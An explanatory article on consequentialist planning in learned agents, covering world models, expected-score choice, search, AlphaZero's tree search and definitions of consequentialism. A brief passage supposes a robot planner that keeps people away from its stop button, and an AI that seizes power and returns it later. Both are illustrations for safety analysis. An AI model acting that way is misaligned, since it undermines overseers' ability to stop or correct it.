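# Consequentialist planning in learned agents: search over futures predicted by a world model

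## The parts of an agent that plans

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents plan by predicting what would follow from each possible action, scoring the predicted futures, and taking the action whose predicted future scores best. This is called consequentialist planning, a term that here describes how a system chooses, not a theory of ethics. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s, at first with scoring rules that programmers wrote. In more recent systems, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, learns some parts of the planner from data or practice.

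Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems can learn by trial and error to collect reward. The terms below mostly follow the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

### The vocabulary

For a robot that delivers parcels in a small town, the state is its situation at a given moment: where it is, which parcel it is carrying, and how much charge its battery holds. An action is anything the robot can do in that state, such as turning left at a fork.

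A policy maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action. At the fork, a policy might give left 0.7 and right 0.3. The mapping can come from something as simple as a lookup table or from a long computation, which may include search.

A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict what follows from an action. The robot's might be a street map and the odds that a certain bridge is open, while a chess program's is the rules of chess. Some world models list every possible outcome with its probability, and others generate one outcome at a time at random, according to those probabilities. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with the sum of a dozen dice. It is easy to write a program that rolls twelve simulated dice and adds them up, but a full table of the sums and their probabilities takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

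The objective is the standard an agent uses to score each future. A future in which a parcel arrives on time might score 10, and one in which it arrives late might score 6. In reinforcement learning, the objective is usually expressed as a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and training aims to maximize the total. Designers have to choose the reward carefully. Sutton and Barto argue that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to do that and lose the game.

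A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. This estimate can differ sharply from the immediate reward. A delivery robot earns nothing for entering an empty side street, but the street has a high value if it leads straight to the customer's door. In tic-tac-toe, a value function can be a table that lists the estimated chance of winning from each position.

A rollout is one future simulated in the world model, such as one in which the robot turns left, finds the bridge open and delivers the parcel. The term comes from backgammon, where "rolling out" a position means playing it to the end many times with random dice. The horizon is how far ahead the predictions run. With a horizon of one street, the robot would compare the two turnings at the fork, but its simulations would stop before the bridge. Discounting limits foresight more gradually, by multiplying a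 reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the tenth step from now counts for about 3.9.

### Choosing by expected score

The basic rule of planning joins these parts together. For each action, take the futures that the world model predicts, multiply the score of each by its probability, and add up the results. Then choose the action with the highest total. In symbols:

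score(a) = Σ P(f | s, a) × U(f)

Here, s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and f is a possible future. P(f | s, a) is the probability the world model assigns to f if the agent takes action a in state s, and U(f) is the score the objective assigns to f. The sum is over all possible futures.

Suppose the robot stands at a fork. The left road crosses a bridge, and the world model predicts an 80% chance that it is open. If the bridge is open, the trip is worth 10. If it is blocked, the robot can either take a detour, worth 6, or wait for the bridge to reopen, worth 3. The right road avoids the river and is worth 9 for certain.

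The calculation has to start with the blocked bridge. If the robot will still choose by the same rule when it gets there, it will take the detour, so that branch is worth 6. The left road then scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 and the right road scores 9, so the robot goes left.

If the chance of a blocked bridge rises to 40%, the left road scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, and the robot goes right. The two roads tie at 25%. The new prediction reversed the choice without any change in the objective. Someone who saw only the reversal could not tell which part of the robot had changed, since raising the value of the right road from 9 to 9.5 would have had the same effect.

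An action's score also depends on what the agent will do afterwards. If the robot were going to pick at random between the detour and the wait, a blocked bridge would be worth 4.5. The left road would then score 8.9 even at the original odds, and the right road would score higher.

In real problems, an agent can rarely compute the whole sum, but it can estimate the sum by running rollouts and averaging their scores, which adds some noise. In a batch of ten simulated left turns at the original odds, three or more will meet a blocked bridge about a third of the time. The average then drops to 8.8 or lower, which makes the right road look better by comparison than it is. With a thousand rollouts, that mistake becomes very rare.

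### Searching forwards and working backwards

Search means using the world model to generate and compare several candidate actions, or sequences of actions, before acting. Forward search starts from the present state and applies the world model to every available action, then to every action available after that, building a tree of possible futures.

Backward chaining starts from the goal and works back through the steps needed to reach it. To hand over the parcel, the robot must be at the customer's door. To get to the door, it must come up Mill Lane, and to reach Mill Lane, it must cross the bridge or take the ring road. The planner keeps adding earlier steps until it reaches the robot's current position. This works well when the goal is one specific situation with few ways to reach it. Chess programs search forwards because a game can end in an immense number of different checkmates.

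Scores nevertheless travel backwards through a tree that forward search has built, just as the blocked bridge came before the fork in the robot's calculation. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the general form of this backward induction to the mathematician Richard Bellman. For an agent that always takes its best action, it reads:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ V(s′)]

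Each action in a state s has a value, which is the reward r for the next step plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. The value of s is the largest of these. The equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it, so a program can start at the ends of the tree, where the outcomes are clear, and work up to the root.

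Against an opponent, a program can use minimax, which takes the maximum score at the program's turns and the minimum at the opponent's, assuming the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. In an example from Plaat, the player has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The final scores are 6, 1 and 2 after the first move, 3, 4 and 2 after the second, and 1, 6 and 5 after the third. The opponent's best replies leave the player with 1, 2 and 1, so the second move is correct, even though the highest score, 6, is possible only after the other two.

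### Why the futures multiply

That tree has 3² = 9 endings because it has three branches at each point and is two moves deep. In general, a tree with branching factor b (the number of possible continuations at each point) and depth d has b^d endings. Each extra step of foresight therefore multiplies the work by b, and this growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the size of this search for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). As Hsu (2013) explains in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120 variations. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so a program can avoid some repeated work by storing the positions it has already examined. This saves a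 lot of work, but there are still far too many positions to examine. Plaat puts the number at about 10^47, and visiting them all at a billion positions a second would take some 3 × 10^30 years.

Shannon's paper describes both of the usual remedies. One is to examine fewer branches. Shannon contrasted a "Type A" program, which examines every move, with a "Type B" program, which examines only plausible moves and follows the forceful lines further. Cutting the branches at each point from 30 to five reduces the number of endings six moves deep from 729 million to 15,625. But if the best move looks pointless at first glance, the program may never examine it.

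The other remedy is to stop the search early and estimate the value of the position reached. Early chess programs computed this estimate from weighted features such as the pieces left on the board, their freedom to move and the safety of the king. The estimate is least reliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces. If White has just taken a queen, the estimate strongly favors White, even if Black will take White's queen on the next move. Shannon therefore wanted the program to apply its estimate only where "some quasi-stability has been established" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*).

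Search and value estimates can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Sutton and Barto observe that if the world model is perfect but the value function is not, deeper search will usually give better choices, and searching to the end of the game removes the effect of the value function's errors. Gerald Tesauro found that deeper search improved the moves of TD-Gammon, his 1990s backgammon program, but took longer, and with a few seconds per move the program could look only a few steps ahead. A good value function allows even a shallow search to find good moves. In later programs such as AlphaZero, a neural network both guides which branches are searched and estimates the value of the positions where the search stops.

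### Agents that learn without a world model

Reinforcement learning can produce a capable agent that does no planning. The agent acts and receives rewards, and a training procedure adjusts its policy to make actions with good results more likely. Because a reward may come long after the action that earned it, many methods also learn a value function, which lets them judge an action before the final outcome is known.

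In games, agents often practice through self-play, training against copies of themselves. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the games stay challenging. Self-play also doesn't require records of expert play.

A model-free agent is trained with no world model built into its design and runs no search when it acts. A model-based agent has a world model, whether given or learned, and uses it to plan. Suppose the town closes the bridge for repairs. A model-based robot needs one new number in its world model, and it will turn right the next time it plans. A model-free robot has only a learned tendency to turn left at the fork. Unless its observations include the closure and its training covered such cases, it has to make some bad trips before that tendency weakens.

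A bad world model cannot harm the performance of model-free methods, and Sutton and Barto recommend them where building an accurate model is the hard part of the problem. These methods can also produce behaviour that looks like foresight. Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe player that learns the value of each position by playing many games against a fallible opponent. It uses the rules to work out the position after each of its possible moves, but it has no model of the opponent and never searches through sequences of moves. Against a short-sighted opponent, it would still learn to set traps several moves deep. A clever-looking sequence of actions is therefore weak evidence that an agent planned it.

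### Planning before the moment of choice

An agent can also use its world model ahead of time, improving a policy or value function with simulated experience so that it can consult the result later. Sutton and Barto call this background planning. Their example is Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns from each real step, records what happened in a simple world model, and then practises on simulated steps drawn from that model. To choose a move, the agent just looks up values in a table. Sutton and Barto tried Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 squares. Without simulated practice, the agent needed about 25 trips to come close to the best route. With five simulated steps for every real one it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed three.

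In decision-time planning, the agent searches forward from its current state, picks one action, and typically discards most of the calculation before searching again from the next state. This focuses the computation on the situation the agent actually faces, but each search takes time, so the method suits chess, where a program may have minutes for a move, better than it suits a robot that must react immediately to avoid a wall. An agent can train for millions of steps inside a world model and then act from a fixed policy with no search, so using a world model in training does not by itself make an agent a planner when it acts.

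Decision-time planning is also the more flexible of the two when the objective changes. As Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, an agent can learn its world model from data without rewards and then plan for any reward function, though choosing each action takes much longer. If the town asks the robot to save battery charge instead of time, the planner can immediately score the same predicted trips by battery use, while a policy trained for speed needs retraining.

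Which approach performs better depends on how it is implemented. Alver and Precup (2022) compared them in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* on problems that call for fast responses. Background planning performed better in the classical versions of the two approaches, but decision-time planning did as well or better in the modern versions, both when the agent had to learn its world model as it went along and when it had to transfer what it had learned to a changed task.

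## What makes a choice consequentialist

A policy trained without a world model can produce moves that look planned, so a definition of consequentialist choice has to refer to how the agent chooses its action. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, an agent thinks as a consequentialist when it takes an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers.

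His example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Expecting this system to make itself more intelligent requires four assumptions: that it can forecast what would follow from trying and from not trying, that it forecasts more paperclips if it tries, that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and that it outputs the action with the better forecast. A weather model makes forecasts but does not rank the outcomes, while a chess commentator forecasts and ranks lines of play but makes no moves.

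When forecasts are uncertain, the agent needs a number for each outcome, not just a ranking. If the delivery robot's detour were worth 4 instead of 6, the robot would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but the left road's score would fall from 9.2 to 8.8. The right road scores 9, so the robot would go right.

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't prescribe an algorithm. Forward search satisfies it, and so does backward chaining.

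### The ethical theory of the same name

In philosophy, consequentialism is a theory of right and wrong. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives a standard statement of it, which is that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. An action can meet this standard whatever the person who did it was thinking. A driver who takes a wrong turning and so avoids a crash may have done the right thing without foreseeing the crash.

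Calling a choice consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't imply that it is morally good or that it turns out well. A burglar who compares three ways into a house and picks the one least likely to wake the owners is choosing as a consequentialist. So is a robot that turns left because it predicts that the bridge is probably open, even if the bridge turns out to be blocked.

Elizabeth Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" in her 1958 article "Modern Moral Philosophy". According to *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe* (2020), she meant it as an insult, but the theory's main supporters soon adopted it with pride. Scholars disagree about how close her meaning was to the modern one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) emphasizes her objection to the narrower view that it makes no difference whether a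 person intends a result. But she also said consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best possible consequences, which is close to Hájek's wording. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, which compares evolution, animal learning and human foresight, uses the word for a kind of reasoning.

### Goals about the future and constraints on conduct

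Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, offer a formal definition that applies to goals. A goal is consequentialist if an observer can judge success entirely from the future state of the world, whatever path led there. In symbols:

MI(actions; goal | future states) ≤ ε

The vertical bar means "given". MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. "Actions" means the agent's early actions, "future states" a short run of later states, and "goal" whether the agent achieved its goal; ε is a number close to zero. Someone who knows the future states would therefore learn almost nothing more from the early actions about whether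 the agent succeeded.

The same quantity can be written as a difference between two amounts of uncertainty, with H for uncertainty:

MI(actions; goal | future states) = H(goal | future states) − H(goal | future states, actions)

Suppose the robot's goal is to have the parcel on the customer's doorstep at noon. During the morning, its route helps predict whether it will succeed, because some routes are more likely to work than others. At noon, an observer can look at the doorstep and see whether the goal was met. The robot's actions affected success only through the state they produced, so once that state is known, the mutual information between the route and success is zero.

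Now consider a rule that the robot must never drive on the pavement. Suppose the parcel always arrives, but on half of the trips the robot uses the pavement. The parcel on the doorstep leaves an observer with one bit of uncertainty about whether the robot obeyed the rule. A record of its movements removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit, and the rule fails the test for a consequentialist goal. For constraints of this kind, Barnett and Gillen reverse the formula:

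MI(future states; constraint | early actions and states) ≤ ε

Someone who watched the whole drive learns nothing more about the pavement rule from seeing where the parcel ended up. Barnett and Gillen's own examples include always acting kindly, always following a particular procedure, and human reactions such as flinching, disgust and fear of heights.

Many tasks combine a goal with constraints. Barnett and Gillen's example is winning at chess, which a programmer can specify by listing the legal moves and describing checkmate. Neither formula fits this combination. A final position may show checkmate but not that the winner moved a rook diagonally ten moves earlier, so the record of moves adds information. The final position adds information too, because ten legal opening moves don't determine the winner. In practice, a chess program usually generates only legal moves. The only uncertainty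 is then whether it reaches checkmate, so the formula for consequentialist goals holds again.

What the definition covers depends on what the future state includes. If the state at noon includes tyre marks on the pavement, or the robot's own memory of its trip, an observer can reconstruct the path, so the pavement rule counts as a goal about the future. Barnett and Gillen note that the definition works better when the state contains only facts relevant to the goal. Deciding which facts are relevant still takes some judgement, since tyre marks are clearly relevant to a rule about pavements.

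Constraints on actions also tend to become constraints on outcomes when people try to close their loopholes. An agent that follows a rule against false statements can still mislead people by telling them selected truths. A stronger rule against manipulation is easier to state in terms of outcomes, such as whether the listener's beliefs became less accurate. Barnett and Gillen similarly argue that the law defines murder by outcome, intent and causal influence because a ban on recognizably murderous actions would hardly slow a determined killer.

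A ranking of distant future states can't fully express some aims. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of humans remaining in control of an AI. Such a ranking can capture only whether humans end up in control, and an AI could satisfy that by taking power now and handing it back much later. Byrnes proposes a planner that scores each plan on both the paperclips it would eventually produce and how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the two scores. He thinks an agent can care about future states and other things at once, as people do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* likewise argues that much of the safety of AI systems will depend more on motives to reject certain actions than on concern for the right long-term outcomes.

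Byrnes reserves the word "consequentialism" for preferences about future states. A commenter objected that preferences about a whole course of events are also preferences about consequences in the physical world. Choosing by expected score allows both kinds of preference, because U(f) scores an entire future, including what happens along the way. The robot can subtract five points from any future in which it drives on the pavement and then search as before. A planner can therefore respect constraints on conduct while choosing by predicted futures.

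### Three claims about an agent

Barnett and Gillen classify goals with formulas that do not involve search. They call an AI "behaviorally consequentialist" if it reliably achieves outcomes despite unfamiliar obstacles. Someone who calls an agent a consequentialist may be making this claim about its behaviour, or a claim about the process behind each choice or about how the agent came to behave as it does.

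The behavioural claim is that the agent's actions look aimed at an outcome. The usual evidence is that the outcome still occurs when circumstances change. For example, a spectator can predict that a very strong chess player will win more confidently than they can predict any particular move. This robustness is a matter of degree. In an example from Barnett and Gillen, a walking robot might recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall.

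Arbital argues that as a chess program becomes much stronger than any human, descriptions such as "it tries to control the center" stop predicting moves that "it tries to win" doesn't also predict. A commenter imagined two superhuman programs, a daring attacker and a cautious defender, whose styles an expert could tell apart. Both claims can be true if several moves win and style affects only which of them the program chooses.

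The search claim is that the agent compared candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and acted on the result. The claim is about the agent's internal process for choosing, and an agent is a consequentialist planner if the claim is true of it.

The selection claim is that training or evolution preserved the behaviour because similar behaviour had led to the outcome in the past. This requires no forecast. Arbital calls systems "pseudoconsequentialist" if they act somewhat as if they foresaw the outcome but make no explicit forecasts. Examples are a program that learns to play Pong by repeating whatever won before and a rat that runs a maze by repeating the turns that led to food. Their behaviour keeps producing the outcome only while the game or maze stays much the same.

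Behaviour alone often leaves even the goal uncertain. In an example that Byrnes discusses, a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap it back, and keeps doing this. The customer is wasting money if they care which pizza they eat, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to and from the kitchen.

Yudkowsky nevertheless infers much about how an agent works inside from its behaviour. In a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he observed that people get food in one environment and get it again in a different one. He concluded that something inside people must be "effectively searching" for movements that end in food (Ngo and Yudkowsky). The inference is strong when the environment is new to both the person and their ancestors, but weaker when evolution or earlier learning has already covered both environments, because a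 separate habit for each could produce the same result. Yudkowsky describes people as containing fragments of consequentialism, which he thinks explain why their actions work at all, but he doesn't claim that people are perfect planners.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the three claims to some cases in which they come apart. Each verdict is relative to a particular outcome.

| Case and outcome | Does behaviour look aimed at it? | Does the system search over predictions of it? | Did selection favour actually producing it? |
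|---|---|---|---|
| A squirrel eats; offspring | Yes, in a familiar environment | No | Yes |
| A thermostat; a warm room | Yes, within narrow limits | No | Not through training |
| A chess program that searches; a win | Yes | Yes | Only if it learned from results |
| A lookup table copied from a planner; the planner's goal | Yes, where its entries apply | No, though the planner did | No |
| An imitator of human planners; the humans' goals | Yes, where it imitates well | Not settled by its behaviour | Not directly |

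*Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* gives the example of a male squirrel that eats a nut today and may father more young months later, because it digests the nut, stores some of the energy as fat, survives the winter on that fat and then mates. The squirrel doesn't foresee any of this, and it doesn't need to. Natural selection favoured squirrels with an appetite because they left more descendants.

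The squirrel itself learns from more immediate effects. A food that supplies calories without causing sickness strengthens its habit of eating foods that taste similar. Rayo and Robson (2012) explain in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* why this arrangement is useful. Over a long history, evolution has established that food is advantageous, but only the individual knows where food is today. A squirrel might therefore search its memory for the best route to a nut without planning for offspring. The arrangement breaks down when the environment changes. If famine becomes rare, animals may keep eating far more than is good for them.

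Some animals seem to reason backwards from a goal. Yudkowsky cites work by Dohl from 1970 in which chimpanzees chose between two keys. One opened the first of five transparent boxes, each holding the key to the next, with food in the last. The other started a similar series that did not lead to food. The chimpanzees learned to choose correctly, which suggests they could trace the series from the food back to the first key. Yudkowsky knew of no species outside the primates that could do this. A commenter replied that crows and their relatives, octopuses, and whales and dolphins can.

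A thermostat compares the current temperature with a set point and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. It has no representation of what the heating will do. It runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window, which looks purposeful, but it keeps sending the same signal if someone disconnects the heater. Arbital similarly describes an air conditioner as an artifact that people selected from many possible designs because running it would produce cold air. The engineers did the forecasting, though they may also have tested prototypes and kept the ones that worked, which is a modest form of selection by actual results.

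The chess program satisfies the search claim because it compares moves by the positions they are likely to lead to. Arbital calls such a program a consequentialist over a narrow domain. It qualifies without any training if programmers wrote its search and scoring rules by hand. AlphaZero also satisfies the selection claim, because its neural network learned from the results of games.

Suppose the robot's owners run a planner overnight on every situation they can list, record the best turn for each, and install only the resulting lookup table in the robot. The next day, the robot drives exactly as the planner would have. This is an extreme form of background planning. The search claim is true of the process that produced the table but not of the robot at the fork. The selection claim is false because the planner's predictions, not the results of actual trips, determined the entries. If the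 planner wrongly predicted that the bridge would be open, the robot will keep driving to the bridge until someone replaces the table.

A complete table is practical only for small problems. In the dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that an effective rulebook of the form "if you observe this, do that" would need an unmanageable number of rules to handle a complicated world. If the town has 30 roads, each open or closed, the table would need 2^30 rows, more than a billion, before it accounted for parcels or battery charge. Good performance across a huge range of new situations is therefore evidence that a system isn't using a plain lookup table, though a system can compress its rules in many ways without searching.

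The imitator is the hardest to classify. Training adjusts it to match what human planners did, whether or not their plans worked. An imitator trained on a poor chess player's games will learn to make losing moves. The results of the human plans influence the imitator at most indirectly, for example if someone chose only successful planners for it to imitate.

Arbital claims that an AI that imitates a human consequentialist must represent consequentialism internally. The lookup table is a counterexample when the situations are few enough to memorize. The claim is more plausible for an imitator that copies human planning on problems unlike its training examples. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed detecting shallow imitation by giving the system a problem slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. Success would be weaker evidence, since it would show that the system had learned something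 general but not that it had searched. More direct evidence of search has to come from the network's internal activity.

### Search as one part of a system

Even a system that contains a search may use it for only some of its decisions. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes systems that run search as one subroutine from systems whose every output comes from a single search.

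Suppose a delivery robot follows fixed rules for most things. It delivers parcels in the order they arrived, charges its battery when the level falls below 20%, and stops when someone presses its stop button. It uses search only to choose routes. Changing how it scores routes will change only its routes, and it will still stop when someone presses the button, whatever route the planner selects.

In a second robot, one search chooses the order of deliveries, when to recharge, how to reply to customers and how long to keep planning. If its world model includes the stop button, the search will compare futures in which someone presses it with futures in which nobody does. Pressing the button delays parcels, so a plan that keeps people away from it can score higher than one that doesn't, unless the objective gives some weight to the button.

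Many systems lie between these two robots. A chess program may take its opening moves from a stored list and search only after that. People plan holidays step by step, but they don't choose every word or gesture by comparing futures. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently capable machine might need to choose even its own thoughts by their expected consequences.

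## How AlphaZero searches when it knows the rules

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that it had beaten a champion program in each game. AlphaZero's designers wrote its search procedure, so we know it is a consequentialist planner without having to infer this from its play.

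AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. The two programs search in almost the same way, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) gives the fullest account of the method.

### Exact rules and learned estimates

AlphaZero's world model is the rules of the game, which its designers programmed. For any position and legal move, the rules give the next position without error, and they determine when a game is over and who has won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the program, lists the few other things the designers supplied. The network's inputs and outputs match the grid of the board, the amount of random variation in training depends on the typical number of legal moves, and very long games of chess and shogi count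 as draws. AlphaZero has no stored openings and no table of piece values.

AlphaZero is given the rules, and its network learns everything else. The network takes a position and produces a policy, which assigns a probability to each move, and a value estimate, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In chess, the policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program uses the rules to set the probability of every illegal move to zero.

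The rules determine where a move leads, but not which move the opponent will choose. AlphaZero searches the opponent's turns the same way it searches its own, but from the opponent's point of view, so it is in effect planning against a copy of itself.

### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, since early versions of the method evaluated a Go position by averaging the results of many rollouts, which are partly random games played from that position to the end. Plaat recalls that the method upset researchers trained on minimax because it deliberately leaves some moves unexamined, yet it worked much better in Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 combined rollouts with its network's estimates. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero evaluate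 positions with the network alone.

For each move in the tree, the program stores three main numbers. The prior, P, is the probability that the policy gave the move. The visit count, N, is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached.

Every simulation begins at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position s, the program selects the move a with the highest score:

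Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here, ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves available at s, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to the alternatives slowly raise it.

Suppose c is 1 and a position offers three moves. The search has not yet tried the third, so the program gives it a starting value of 0. There have been 15 visits in total, and √15 is about 3.87.

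| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 3.87 / 11 = 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 3.87 / 6 = 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3.87 / 1 = 0.39 | 0.39 |

The search explores the second move next, even though the policy gave the first move twice the probability.

The walk continues until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The program adds this position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy's probabilities become the priors of the moves available there. The program then backs up the value estimate along the path, adding one visit to each move and including the estimate in that move's average. The estimate changes sign between one player's moves and the other's, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. If the game has ended, the program backs up the actual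 result instead.

In the example, suppose the network gives the new position a value of −0.9 for the player choosing among the three moves. The second move's average falls from 0.3 to (5 × 0.3 − 0.9) / 6 = 0.1, and its score drops to 0.27. The third move now has the highest score, 0.40, so the next simulation tries it. If the new positions had kept the average at 0.3, the search would have visited the second move four times in a row before trying the third.

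AlphaZero's search partly solves the problem with Shannon's selective program, which might never examine a good move that looked pointless. The bonus for an untried move keeps growing as long as its prior is above zero, so the search will eventually try it. This can take a long time. If an untried move has a prior of 0.001 and the best alternative scores about 0.5, the search will make about 250,000 visits to other moves first.

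When the simulations run out, the program chooses its move by visit counts. A single estimate that is much too high can give a rarely visited move the best average, but a move collects many visits only if its average holds up. The probability of playing a move is:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum is over all moves b available at the current position, and the temperature τ controls how much randomness remains. Suppose 800 simulations give the three moves 200, 560 and 40 visits. With a temperature of 1, the program plays them with probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%, which adds variety to its training games. With a temperature of 0.5, the second move's probability rises to 88%. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited move. It then keeps the part of the tree below that move and discards the rest.

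AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. In a typical chess position, that is too few to examine every possible move and reply. Concentrating the simulations on promising lines lets AlphaZero follow them much further and change its preferred move as the search continues. Silver and colleagues show one search from a chess match at stages between a hundred and a million simulations, in which AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to c6 but eventually advanced a different pawn to d5.

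### Averages instead of minimax

Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches which cannot affect the result. AlphaZero instead averages its estimates. Averaging equally over all the opponent's replies would be misleading, because a good opponent will avoid bad replies. AlphaZero's selection rule sends most visits to the best replies, which reduces this problem and moves the average towards the minimax value as the search grows.

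Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because it reduces the effect of the network's errors. Suppose ten positions are all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates are 0.5 too high for five of them and 0.5 too low for the others. The average estimate is 0, which is correct, but the maximum is 0.5, because taking the maximum selects a position the network overestimated. Minimax can carry the largest errors up to the root of the tree in this way.

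The argument depends on some of the network's estimates being too high and others too low. If the network overrates every position of a certain kind, averaging its estimates for a thousand of them gives an answer as wrong as any single estimate.

### How the network learns from the search

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so at first the program plays at random. It plays both sides of each game and searches before every move. For each position, it records the move probabilities π that came out of the search and the final result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

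loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

The first term measures how far the value estimate v was from the actual result. If the estimate was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the policy p was from the search probabilities. If the policy gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gave them 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, the term is 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the policy matched the search. The penalty makes the network less likely to fit quirks of particular games.

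A search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate the search. The next search then uses better priors and values, and its results become the network's next training target. The network also learns from the results of finished games, which tie its training to actual wins and losses. Without them, it would learn only to match searches that relied on its own estimates.

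AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, using 1,600 simulations to choose each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. That network predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49% for the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

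Self-play also led AlphaGo Zero to learn Go in an unusual order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program learned them only much later in training, after many subtler ideas.

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess and shogi. It estimates the expected result rather than the chance of a win, because chess and shogi can end in draws. It also doesn't use AlphaGo Zero's shortcut of treating rotations and reflections of a Go board as equivalent. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 specialized chips generating the games. In chess, AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish, a leading traditional program, after four hours.

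### What search adds to playing strength

To measure the contribution of search, Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's final network play without it, always choosing the move with the highest probability. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds per move, was rated 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. By the same formula, the 2,130-point gap means the network would win roughly one game in 200,000, though the formula is less reliable for such a wide gap.

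Even without search, the network was a strong player, with a rating close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The gap between the network's ratings with and without search also understates what search contributed, because the network learned to play by imitating searches. Other networks may depend less on search, and researchers have since trained chess networks that play strongly without it.

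AlphaZero searches more selectively than Stockfish. In their 1,000-game match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. According to *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best traditional programs tens of millions.

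The number of positions searched per second is a poor measure of total computation, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations requires a pass through a large network and the programs ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four specialized chips and 44 ordinary processor cores, while Stockfish, which cannot use such chips, ran on 44 cores alone.

AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. The chess site chess24 reports that Stockfish won when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth of the time. AlphaZero therefore needed some search to win, but a good network let it win with a much smaller search than Stockfish's. Silver and colleagues think the network may compensate for searching fewer positions by focusing on the most promising variations, as Shannon had proposed.

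### A proof checker in place of the rules

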